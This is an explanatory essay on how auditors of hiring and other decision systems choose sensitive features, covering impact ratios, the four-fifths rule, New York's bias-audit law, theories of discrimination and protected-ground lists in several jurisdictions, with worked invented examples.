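# Choosing the sensitive features in a fairness audit: why the choice is subjective and how it limits what the audit shows

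## What a group fairness audit compares, and where the choice of features enters

A group fairness audit tests whether a decision system produces different results for different groups of people. A decision system is any procedure that takes recorded facts about a person and returns a decision or a score, for example to determine whom to interview, whose loan to approve, or which defendant to flag as likely to reoffend. Some systems are rules that somebody wrote down, but many are now models that a computer fits to past cases. Each past case pairs a set of features (the recorded facts, such as years of experience or a test result) with a label (the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict, such as whether a manager later rated the employee highly). The model is then used to predict outcomes that aren't yet known for new people. Because people made the records used as labels, the labels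 can reflect past unfairness. If managers used to rate women harshly, a model that predicts ratings accurately will predict low ones for women.

Unfairness can have many causes, but an auditor can look for it without knowing them. The guide *Fairness in Machine Learning* from Fairlearn, a software package for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, defines unfair behaviour by its impact on people, not by its intent or origin. Assessing group fairness then means finding which groups are at risk of harm. The features that define those groups are called sensitive features, and an audit compares people along them because a difference there might be unfair. A measured difference in decisions or errors is called a disparity, which may or may not be unfair.

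### From features to ratios

The auditor first chooses one or more sensitive features, such as sex, and divides each into categories, such as women and men. The auditor then computes the same rate for every category and compares the rates.

New York City has turned this procedure into law for hiring. Since 2023 an employer there may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the two quantities at the centre of the audit. One is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the decision under audit:

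selection rate = number of people selected from the group ÷ number of people in the group

If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The other quantity is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the comparison group

Under the New York rule, a category's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest category's selection rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. In an example from the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. By race and ethnicity, white applicants have the highest rate, at 52%. Black or African American applicants have the lowest, at 44% (170 of 390), and an impact ratio of 0.84. Fairlearn's "demographic parity ratio" is calculated the same way, by dividing the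 lowest group's rate by the highest group's.

Some tools score people without selecting anyone. For these tools, the New York rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82.

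The section on bias audits sets no minimum impact ratio. The usual yardstick is the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, so 0.82 would not trigger one. The rule appears in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, 2024). If the highest group selection rate is 50%, a group with a rate below 40% falls short. Federal agencies generally take such a shortfall as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it selects people who can do the job.

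Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying, while a larger gap may not count if it rests on a handful of people or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The rule therefore helps identify cases that need a closer look. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) repeats other researchers' description of it as only a "crude test".

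The 0.8 threshold's legal footing in the United States has also become shaky. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Federal backing for the 0.8 threshold could disappear, but auditors could still compute an impact ratio, and New York's rule contains its own definition of one.

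Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. Two other rates do. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, define them by sorting people according to what the system decided and what the true outcome was. In hiring, a true positive is a capable applicant whom the tool selects, and a false negative is a capable applicant whom it rejects. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom it selects, and a true negative is an unsuitable one whom it rejects. An auditor counts the four kinds within each group and computes:

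true positive rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

The true positive rate is the share of suitable people who are selected, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people who are selected.

Two groups can have the same selection rate but different error rates. Imagine two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 people who would do the job well. The tool selects 30 capable applicants and 10 others from the first group, and 20 capable applicants and 20 others from the second. Both groups have a selection rate of 40%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the true positive rate, the share of capable applicants who are selected, is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second. Fairlearn's guide notes that it is sometimes impossible to have both equal selection rates and equal error rates,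 and that there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

Error rates also require more data. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can only guess the number of false negatives. New York's rule requires only selection rates or scoring rates.

### The features a model uses and the features an audit compares

The features that go into a model need not be the ones an auditor uses to compare its results. An auditor can compare results for women and men even if the model never had access to anyone's sex, provided that it was recorded elsewhere. According to Fairlearn's guide, calling a feature "sensitive" means only that designers should be sensitive to it when they assess fairness. The model can still use the feature, and the guide says that including it may be better in some cases.

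Some systems use a sensitive feature as an input. Höltgen and Oliver cite an Austrian algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed people, which used gender as an input. Officials answered complaints about discrimination by saying that the predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labour market.

Leaving the sensitive feature out of a model is called "fairness through unawareness". An audit is still necessary, because the model can infer much of the missing feature from proxies, which are features that partly reveal it, as a postcode may reveal ethnicity. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small statistical correlation with being female. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately.

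Höltgen and Oliver think critics have been too hard on unawareness, the practice of leaving the sensitive feature out of a model's inputs. They show, with theory and several datasets, that this can shrink the gap in selection rates with almost no loss of accuracy. But they accept that it is generally not enough to prevent discrimination. When a vendor says "our model does not use race", that describes the model's inputs, and the auditor still has to measure the results.

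To compare groups, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and often nobody has that information. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), found that almost all proposed methods for detecting algorithmic discrimination require demographic data, but that privacy law and corporate caution keep organisations from collecting it.

### An invented hiring tool

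Suppose that an employer uses a tool to screen 2,000 job applicants, and the tool selects 800 of them for interview. An auditor compares the applicants by sex and by race. The employer records every applicant as belonging to one of two racial groups, A or B.

| Feature | Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.0 |
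| Sex | Men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Race | Group A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Race | Group B | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.0 |

The upper two rows and the lower two divide the same 2,000 people in different ways. Every impact ratio is 1.0, the highest possible value, so on these comparisons the tool passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8.

That result depends on the system, the population, the metric, the list of features and the categories.

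An audit can cover one step of a hiring process or the whole process. The invented tool only decides who gets an interview, and managers decide who gets a job. New York's rule requires an audit of such a screening step even though the employer makes the final choice by other means. The EEOC's guidelines start from the total selection process, and if that shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't expect the employer to examine each component. Two auditors following these different approaches could correctly report different ratios for the same company.

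The population is the set of people whose results go into the calculation. New York City lets an auditor pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, and allows test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. A hospital's applicants may be very different from a bank's, so a pooled ratio might not be accurate for either. The ratios also leave out people whose sex or race is unknown, of whom there are 250 in the city's own example.

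The two groups of 100 applicants above had identical selection rates but very different true positive rates, which shows that the choice of metric can change an audit's result. The hiring table contains only selection rates, so nobody can tell from it whether capable women and capable men have the same chance of an interview.

The table covers two features and has no row for age or disability. The 800 selections could be spread evenly across all ages or go almost entirely to people under 40, and every number in the table would be the same.

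Even when everyone agrees on the feature, an audit's results depend on how that feature is divided into categories. The EEOC's guidelines put Asians and Pacific Islanders in one group for record-keeping. New York's rule separates them, and in its illustration Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants have an impact ratio of 0.85 and Asian applicants 0.95. If the two groups were merged, as in the guidelines, 354 of 735 people would advance, for a ratio of about 0.93. The combined ratio hides the lower one, even though the tool's decisions are the same.

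The sensitive features and their categories determine which groups an audit compares, and the auditor or a regulator usually chooses them before anyone computes a rate. Barocas and colleagues write that the choice of sensitive attributes "will generally have profound consequences" because it determines which groups an investigation highlights and what conclusions come from it.

### The trouble with choosing in advance

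Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting* that group fairness metrics depend on a subjective choice. Researchers devised fairness metrics partly to replace personal judgement with something objective, but somebody still has to pick the features that define the groups. Auditors habitually choose race, gender, age, sexual orientation and a few others. The choice is subjective in that the data do not dictate the list, and two competent auditors with the same records could draw up different ones.

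Pelegrina and colleagues criticize lists of sensitive features drawn up beforehand on three grounds. Such a list is "dataset agnostic", meaning the auditor would write down the same features for a credit model in Taiwan as for a bar exam in the United States, without looking at either dataset. It may also omit features that deserve attention. Finally, a listed feature may involve no disparity in the case at hand. For example, a model may give uneven results by race but similar results by gender, and the auditor may learn this only once the model exists. They propose a statistical screen that, before anyone trains a model, ranks features by how strongly they are associated with the label.

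The complaints point to two errors. Omission is leaving out a feature along which the system treats people unfairly, so that the people it harms never appear as a group in the results. Needless inclusion is spending effort on a feature that makes no difference to the system's decisions or errors. Whether an audit has made either error depends on the system and the applicants, since a feature that makes no difference in one company's hiring may matter a great deal in another's. In the invented audit, someone looking only for disparities would call both sex and race needless inclusions. Omission is harder to spot, because the table has no row for a feature the auditor left out.

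## Deciding what makes a feature sensitive

In an audit, a feature is sensitive if differences in outcomes between the groups it defines might be unfair. An auditor can use one of three standards to decide which features qualify. Under the legal standard, a feature is sensitive if the law forbids discrimination based on it. Under the moral standard, it is sensitive if there is a moral reason to worry when people fare worse because of it, whether or not a law covers it. Under the disparity standard, it is sensitive if outcomes differ between the groups it defines, which is roughly how Pelegrina and colleagues define the term.

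These standards produce different lists. Sex is sensitive by the legal standard and by almost everyone's moral standard, but it isn't sensitive by the disparity standard in the invented audit, because the tool selects women and men at the same rate. Suppose that half of the 2,000 applicants in that audit have at least five years' experience, and that the tool selects 600 of these 1,000 applicants but only 200 of the 1,000 with less experience. The impact ratio is 20% ÷ 60%, or 0.33, far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, so experience is very sensitive by the disparity standard. Yet few people would think that the tool wronged the less experienced applicants it rejected, unless experience was a proxy for age, in which case the concern would be age.

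The legal standard is the easiest to apply because an auditor can look up the list of protected features. That list depends on where the system operates and who is making the decision. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) mentions a US act on genetic information that binds employers and health insurers, and notes that the law leaves people free to choose friends and partners by sex or religion. The legal standard is enough for checking whether an employer complies with a statute, but judging whether the tool is fair also means applying the moral standard, and philosophers and legal theorists disagree about what it requires.

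### Why a feature might matter morally

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a bare definition in which discriminating against people means disadvantaging them because of some trait they have. This definition allows any trait, and philosophers have tested it with examples such as being born in a pink hospital or having a first name with fewer than two syllables. Most theories try to explain why race should be a protected trait and the colour of the hospital where someone was born should not, but they give different reasons.

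One reason to treat a feature as sensitive is that it is irrelevant to the task, as race is to doing a job well. But using an irrelevant feature is not enough to make a choice discriminatory. An employer who hires by flipping a coin, or who hires only relatives, ignores merit without discriminating in the usual sense. A relevant feature can also be sensitive. If a restaurant's customers are racist, the owner may lose money by hiring a waiter of a race they dislike, so race is relevant to profits, but turning the waiter away is still discrimination. Wachter adds that relevance means very little once a model is involved, because models look for correlations. If people who like green happen to repay their loans, liking green becomes relevant to lending, so a rule that allowed relevant features would allow every feature a model found useful.

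A second reason is immutability, the idea that nobody should lose out because of something they didn't choose and can't change. It fits race, but it fits religion badly, since people convert, and marital status even worse. Its defenders can rightly reply that it would be unreasonable to ask people to give up their faith to get a job, but that argument protects religion as a fundamental choice rather than as something people can't change. Immutability also covers too much. Wachter cites examples from the legal scholar Patrick Shin, who treats zodiac signs, singing ability and mathematical skill as immutable, though an employer can use them without discriminating in the legal sense. Hardly anyone objects to child labour laws either, though they keep people out of work because of their age, which nobody can change.

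For the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whether a trait matters depends on how society treats the people who have it. In the definition that Holroyd sets out, X discriminates against Y by treating Y worse than Z because Y belongs, or X believes that Y belongs, to a socially salient group to which Z doesn't belong. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member affects how other people treat you in many parts of life. Sex qualifies, because it affects how employers, police officers and voters treat people, but eye colour doesn't. Men are as socially salient a group as women, so an auditor who followed this account would worry about a low selection rate for either. Lippert-Rasmussen would not protect people with a genetic predisposition to some disease, because they are not a socially salient group, although the US act does protect them.

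Other theorists look at which groups are worse off. Khaitan (2015) argues in *A Theory of Discrimination Law* that the point of discrimination law is to remove "abiding, pervasive, and substantial relative group disadvantage". Abiding disadvantage is likely to last. Pervasive disadvantage usually affects more than one part of life, such as work, housing and health, and substantial disadvantage is more than a minor inconvenience. Relative disadvantage means that one group fares worse than a comparable one, as women may compared with men. The characteristic that defines the group must also be either morally irrelevant or valuable, as O'Cinneide summarises the theory in *Justifying Discrimination Law*. This condition allows religion to be protected even though some people choose their religion. According to Wachter, Khaitan cares more about whether the disadvantage is likely to continue than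 whether it has a long history, so unattractive people might qualify for protection and blue-eyed people would not.

Of all these accounts, Khaitan's lets an auditor make the most use of evidence, because researchers can measure whether a group is worse off in several parts of life. But Khaitan is explaining a body of law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that legal and everyday ideas of discrimination may differ. The entry also objects that group-disadvantage accounts cover too much. Low intelligence is associated with poverty, for example, but a university that selects for intelligence doesn't seem to be discriminating. Accounts of this kind also protect women and not men, while an impact ratio flags whichever group has the lower rate. An auditor who held this view would therefore have to read a ratio of 0.7 for men differently from a ratio of 0.7 for women.

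The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds, in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014), that an action wrongfully discriminates when it expresses denigration and the person or body acting has power over the person affected. Firing a woman for being a woman demeans her, given how employers have used a person's sex in past decisions, but firing her for the number of syllables in her surname doesn't. Critics reply that people can also demean their equals, as when a male student shuts a woman out of a study group. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects more fundamentally that breaking a convention about respect matters only because of the harm it does or the attitude behind it. A tourist who unknowingly utters a slur and hurts nobody may have done nothing wrong.

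Hellman's account is also hard to apply in an audit. If a hiring model selects fewer women without having access to anyone's sex, it is unclear what that expresses about women. Hellman recognises the general difficulty and sketches a modified account for policies that lack the clear symbolic meaning of segregation.

Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, asks why the law protects sex, race and religion but not height or hair colour, and answers by combining two of these ideas. A characteristic qualifies if it is generally morally irrelevant and is socially salient in the sense that people widely hold "inequality-laden attitudes" about it. Foran thinks that immutability and group disadvantage often accompany a protected characteristic but aren't necessary. Eidelson, by contrast, doesn't restrict which traits count. His test is whether the decision maker gives a person's interests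 their proper weight, and a decision maker can fail to do that because of someone's favourite colour as well as their race.

Four of the tests, applied to four features, come out like this:

| Feature | Irrelevant to most jobs | Beyond the person's control | Socially salient | Lasting group disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some groups |
| Religion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for some groups |
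| Eye colour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dog ownership | Yes | No | No | No |

### Disability, body weight and dog owners

Pelegrina and colleagues give an example of a feature that seems sensitive for one job and not for another. Physical disability should not ordinarily count against an applicant. But they write that physical work may require some physical abilities, so for those jobs information about disability "should not be considered as sensitive". This conclusion doesn't follow, because although the demands of a job can justify some difference between decisions about disabled applicants and others, nobody can know in advance that the difference in the tool's decisions is the one the job justifies.

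Suppose that the employer in the invented example is hiring for a warehouse job that involves lifting 20 kilograms, and that 200 of the 2,000 applicants report a disability. The tool selects 40 of them (20%) and 760 of the other 1,800 (42%), for an impact ratio of 0.47. Everyone it selects can lift the weight, as can all 1,800 of the other applicants. If 100 of the disabled applicants can't, the tool has selected 40 of the 100 who can, and the ratio among people able to do the job is 0.95. If only 20 can't, the tool has selected 40 of 180, and the ratio is 0.53. In the second case, the tool has rejected 140 disabled applicants who could do the lifting, some of them perhaps deaf. An auditor who had left disability out of the audit because the job is physical would not discover this.

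Lawyers treat these two questions separately. Under the EU's directive on sex discrimination at work, a neutral-looking rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. How strictly to read that exception is a separate problem. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fair Enough?*, a survey of unsettled questions about fair algorithms, that if every feature that predicts the outcome counts as a business necessity, hardly any indirect discrimination is left to find.

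Legal and moral standards treat body weight differently. In the Kaltoft case of 2014, the European Court of Justice held that obesity is not itself a protected ground under the EU's employment directive, which protects an obese worker only if the obesity counts as a disability. An auditor who applied the legal standard in Europe would therefore leave weight off the list. The moral accounts give more support for including it. Most jobs don't depend on a person's weight, and Wachter names obesity among the traits that could arguably deserve protection because of real disadvantage. Immutability gives no clear answer, since people differ considerably in how much they can control their weight.

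Another legal scholar, Iyiola Solanke, has proposed a test of stigma that suits this case. It consists of ten questions, including whether society uses the trait as a label, whether the label has a long history, and whether people with the trait have little social power or are blocked from key resources. On Wachter's reading, the test would add overweight people and people with tattoos to the list. Solanke excludes smokers because society doesn't stigmatise them severely enough. That seems reasonable, but the ten questions have no pass mark, so somebody has to judge how severe the stigma must be. The disparity standard can't settle the matter either, because the employer may never have recorded anyone's weight, and an auditor who did find a gap would still have to ask whether it mattered.

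Wachter writes mainly about groups that legislators never had in mind, which she calls "algorithmic groups". Companies use profiling to sort people into categories such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens" so that they can target advertisements or set prices. Other groups have no name, such as people whose mouse movements follow a similar pattern. She sets aside any groups that correlate with a protected group, since a court could treat those as proxies. Her examples also include Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A, and job applicants who do better if they apply through Chrome than through a default browser such as Safari.

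Dog owners fail nearly all of the usual tests for a sensitive group. Owning a dog is neither immutable nor a fundamental choice like religion. Dog owners have no history of oppression, and a lender can reject them without thinking less of them. Many algorithmic groups are also short-lived, because a model can sort people into new groups before a lasting pattern of disadvantage develops.

Wachter argues that these groups still deserve protection. In her reading, otherwise differing theories of discrimination law share a commitment to people's access to goods such as work, education and credit, which they need to plan their lives. Planning also requires decision criteria that are stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, with a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision. Algorithmic groups undermine this planning. An applicant could give up her dog, but if she doesn't know that it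 counted against her, she has no more control over it than over her age. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability". She traces it to opaque systems, vague explanations, unstable criteria, data that people reveal unintentionally (such as eye movements in a video interview), and groups for which society has no concept.

This explains why a rejected dog owner has a complaint, but it is less clear that the complaint is about dog owners as a group. Somebody without a dog is equally unable to plan around an unannounced criterion, even if the tool accepts her. If the tool selected dog owners and everyone else at equal rates, neither of them would know the criterion. The theory also shares a problem with the older idea of immutability, since eyesight is largely beyond a person's control and airlines are right to test it. Wachter allows exceptions where a feature has a proven or intuitive connection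 to the decision, so she relies on relevance to justify using a feature even though it failed as a test of which features are sensitive. Her argument gives an auditor a reason to ask what data the tool uses, and to list a browser or a flat number as sensitive if it has no evident connection with the job, but it helps less with groups that nobody can describe.

### The argument that the choice is subjective

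These cases supply much of the material for the complaint that an auditor's choice of features is subjective. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An audit reports only on the features that somebody chose.
2. Neither the data nor the fairness metric shows which features matter morally.
3. The available standards disagree about which features matter.
4. So the choice takes a judgement, and careful auditors can differ on it.

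Premise 1 is close to true by definition, except that results for one feature can carry information about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. An auditor who compares only women and men will see women losing their jobs more often, and may then discover that height is the cause. This works only when the two features are correlated. Regoli and colleagues imagine a team that builds a system for ranking job applicants, taking care over gender and nationality. The team's boss then points out that nobody can tell how the system treats people of different religions or political opinions, because the application form has no questions about either.

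The best evidence for premise 2 comes from Pelegrina and colleagues, who set out to automate the choice. In their data on reoffending, the degree of the charge divides defendants into those accused of felonies and those accused of misdemeanours, but they exclude this feature because "it is not assumed as a sensitive one". Their procedure tests each feature's link to the label, but it can mark a feature as sensitive only if the feature is already a candidate. Someone has to choose the candidates beforehand, without the statistics, by deciding that race could be a source of unfairness and the degree of a charge could not.

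A survey of moral opinion cannot settle which features are sensitive, because an auditor with perfect data on public opinion would still have to decide whether to follow it. Regoli and colleagues cite a survey by Albach and Wright, who asked 2,157 online workers what makes it fair for a model to use a feature. Relevance and increased accuracy explained most of the answers. An auditor who adopted this permissive view would find hardly any indirect discrimination. Premise 2 would be too strong, though, if it meant that data are no help. On Khaitan's account, figures on pay, housing and health do much to settle whether a group qualifies, but only for someone who already accepts the account.

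Premise 3 is truer of some features than of others. Race and sex appear on nearly everyone's list, but people disagree about weight, genetic predisposition, poverty and looks. The obvious mechanical rules don't resolve these disagreements well. Keeping only the features that pass every test in the table would exclude religion, while keeping any feature that passes at least one would include eye colour, dog ownership and a large share of everything else the employer has on file. There may still be a right answer, and some of these philosophers may be mistaken. But step 4 depends only on careful people being able to reach different answers, as they do on body weight.

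Regoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a practical angle. The first of their seven "open points" asks which groups of people should be considered protected in a given situation. In their view, settling most of these points takes choices that are "not technical in nature, but rather societal". Four of the five authors work in the data and AI office of Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, so they probably know the problem first-hand, although they state that the views are their own. A bank also benefits if society draws up the list, because it is then harder to blame the bank for what the list leaves out. In lending, the question may be less open than they suggest, since they themselves read a European Commission proposal on consumer credit as protecting every attribute named in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

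### Subjective does not mean arbitrary

The choice of sensitive features is subjective, but people can give reasons for it, so it is more than a matter of taste. Shin, as Wachter reports his view, thinks that the only characteristic the protected groups share is a history of serious injustice and of other people's prejudice. Legislators argued over which groups to include, courts have interpreted the resulting lists, and anyone who thinks a list is wrong can say so in public and give reasons. If an American auditor replaced race with the colour of the hospital where each applicant was born, other auditors would call that a mistake rather than a different but reasonable judgement, and they could explain why.

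This objection refutes the claim that one list is as good as another. The argument above doesn't go that far, and most of it still holds. Public reasoning has produced different lists in different places. Quebec, for example, recognises poverty and "social condition" as a protected ground, while the European Court of Justice has refused to add obesity or chronic illness to the grounds in the employment directive. A list based on history will also tend to miss people whose troubles are new.

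Legislators also have a different task from auditors, because they decide what people may sue over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khaitan holds that the law imposes duties only where they don't unduly burden the employers and others who bear them. An auditor can examine a feature without forbidding anyone to use it, so there can be good reason to compare results for applicants of different weights even where the case for a law against weight discrimination is weak.

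An auditor would need a very good reason to leave out race or sex. Whether to include weight, looks or poverty is a real choice, and another auditor could reasonably decide differently. The auditor should state the standard behind that choice and which features were considered and rejected, so that readers can disagree with something specific. If the question is whether the employer has complied with the law, legal protection is a good reason for choosing the features on the list.

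## Starting from the lists in anti-discrimination law

Most auditors start from a list of protected characteristics, the features on which a particular law forbids discrimination, rather than working out from first principles which features deserve moral concern. They then compare groups along some or all of them. Which features they compare depends partly on whether the list is closed (it names every ground the law covers) or open (it gives examples and leaves room for others).

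### Open and closed lists

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, so its list is open-ended. In *Beyond Silos*, Wolters counts 17 named grounds, including sex, race, disability and age, but also language, property, birth and political opinion, which few auditors examine. Article 21 seldom helps a rejected job applicant directly, because the Charter applies to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. The applicant normally has to rely on national law that implements an EU directive.

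The EU directives have closed lists of protected characteristics. Directive 2000/43 covers racial or ethnic origin, in employment and in areas such as education and housing. Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and job training. Separate directives cover sex. An auditor who followed these directives would therefore check for age discrimination in a hiring tool, but not in one that ranks applicants for a rental flat.

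The auditor of a European credit model starts from an open list, because the directive on consumer credit forbids lenders to discriminate on any ground in Article 21. Member states have had to apply the directive, which Regoli and colleagues discuss as a proposal, since November 20, 2026. Property is one of the Article 21 grounds, but a lender can hardly ignore what a borrower owns, so the directive allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

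The UK's Equality Act 2010 has a closed list of nine characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Public bodies have to consider all nine when they make policy. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Equality Analysis for Move to UC Scaling Phase for Working Age Benefits* goes through the list for a plan to move some 400,000 households from older benefits to Universal Credit. The department estimated that 45% of households with a disability would be entitled to more money, compared with 65% of other households. For gender reassignment, it gave only a definition and a statement that there was no evidence of a disproportionate impact, with no figures. The analysis counts as covering both characteristics, but only the disability figures could have revealed a problem.

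The same document tells staff to look out for claimants who are homeless or have suffered domestic abuse, because these claimants may need help to claim. The department evidently thought they could fare badly, but neither homelessness nor abuse is among the nine characteristics it used to divide its analysis.

American lists vary by sector. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate acts protect workers from discrimination based on disability and, from the age of 40, on age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers marital status, which Title VII does not, and protects adults of any age from age discrimination. A bank that followed these statutes closely would check its lending model, but not its hiring tool, for differences between married and single people.

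### What a closed list did in the Kaltoft case

Karsten Kaltoft worked for the Danish municipality of Billund for 15 years, looking after children in his home, and he was obese throughout. The municipality dismissed him in 2010, saying the number of children had fallen, but it didn't explain why it had picked him rather than another childminder. His union sued, and the Danish court asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law forbids employers to discriminate because of obesity.

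In its 2014 judgment (case C-354/13), the Court refused to extend Directive 2000/78 by analogy to grounds outside its list, such as obesity. Kaltoft could not rely on the open wording of Article 21 either, because the Court held that his case fell outside the Charter's scope. He could therefore claim only disability discrimination, where disability means a long-term limitation that hinders someone's full participation in working life, even if they contributed to it. The Danish court later found that he was not disabled.

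An audit based on a closed list has the same gap. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 applicants in the invented audit are obese, that 50 of them are disabled as a result, and that nobody else is disabled. The tool selects 20% of the obese applicants, disabled or not, and 740 of the other 1,700 (44%). The audit compares the 50 disabled applicants, of whom the tool selected 10, with the remaining 1,950, of whom it selected 790. The impact ratio is 0.49, a clear warning about disability. But the comparison group includes the other 250 obese applicants, whom the tool selected at the same low rate as the disabled applicants. If the employer fixed the tool only for disabled applicants, the tool would pass the audit.

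### Canada's test for adding grounds

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination and names race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, and mental or physical disability "in particular". Courts can add another ground if it is analogous to these. The Supreme Court of Canada added citizenship in *Andrews v Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), when it struck down a rule that only citizens could practise law in the province.

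Under *Corbiere v Canada* (1999), a characteristic is analogous to the listed grounds if people can't change it, or can change it only "at unacceptable cost to personal identity". The claimants belonged to an Indigenous band but lived off its reserve, and a federal statute barred them from voting in band elections. The Court recognised their status as an analogous ground because, for many of them, moving back was not a realistic choice. It has also recognised sexual orientation and marital status, but has refused to recognise occupation. Once accepted, a ground stays on the list for later cases.

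The test is a version of the immutability standard and has the same problems as a moral account. But it gives an auditor a question to ask about an unlisted feature and decided cases to compare it with. Section 15 binds governments, while private employers are covered by human rights statutes whose lists are mostly closed. *Vriend v Alberta* (1998) shows how a court can use the open list to add a ground to a closed one. A Christian college had dismissed a laboratory coordinator for being gay, and Alberta's statute did not mention sexual orientation. The Supreme Court held that the omission violated section 15 and read the missing ground into the statute, a remedy that was not available to Kaltoft.

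### Caste

Caste is a hereditary social rank, best known from South Asia, that can affect whom people marry, hire and promote. India's constitution names it alongside race, religion and sex, but none of the European, British, American or Canadian lists above includes it.

The UK Parliament voted in 2013 to make ministers add caste to the Equality Act's definition of race. In 2018 the government decided not to, reasoning that courts could already treat caste as part of ethnic origin. Seattle added caste to its anti-discrimination law in 2023. California's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but the governor vetoed it, saying that protections such as the one for ancestry already covered caste.

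That argument may be enough for a claimant, who can tell a court what happened and ask it to read "ancestry" broadly, but it doesn't help an auditor who uses the standard American categories. If a tool favours applicants with surnames common among high castes, the auditor will group the applicants it favours with many of those it rejects under "Asian".

### The features in a New York audit

The laws above restrict what employers may do, and an auditor has to turn those restrictions into a list of comparisons. New York City's Local Law 144, however, specifies the comparisons. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it on July 5, 2023.

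*The Rules of the City of New York* require the auditor to calculate rates for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the categories come from a form that employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The city's worked example has two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations, so an audit covers only these 23 categories.

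The audit that New York City requires omits age, disability, pregnancy, religion and sexual orientation. Fortune (2021) reported that Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the absence of age and disability when the bill passed. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and others, which found that industry lobbying helped keep the audit law's focus this narrow. The city's general Human Rights Law is much broader, and since November 2023 it has covered height and weight. An applicant in New York can therefore sue over a rejection based on weight, but the required audit does not report results by weight.

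| Feature | EU employment directives | UK Equality Act | US federal employment law | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | From 40 | No |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of sex | No |
| Marital status | No | Marriage and civil partnership only | No | No |
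| Body weight | Only if disabling | Only if disabling | Only if disabling | No |
| Caste | Not named | Not named | Not named | No |

An auditor can do more than the law requires. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, describes the requirements as a minimum.

An auditor can also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the invented audit of 2,000 applicants, this applies to any category with fewer than 40 people. In the city's example of a tool that selects applicants, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8 (0.789), which fails the four-fifths rule. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could leave this result out.

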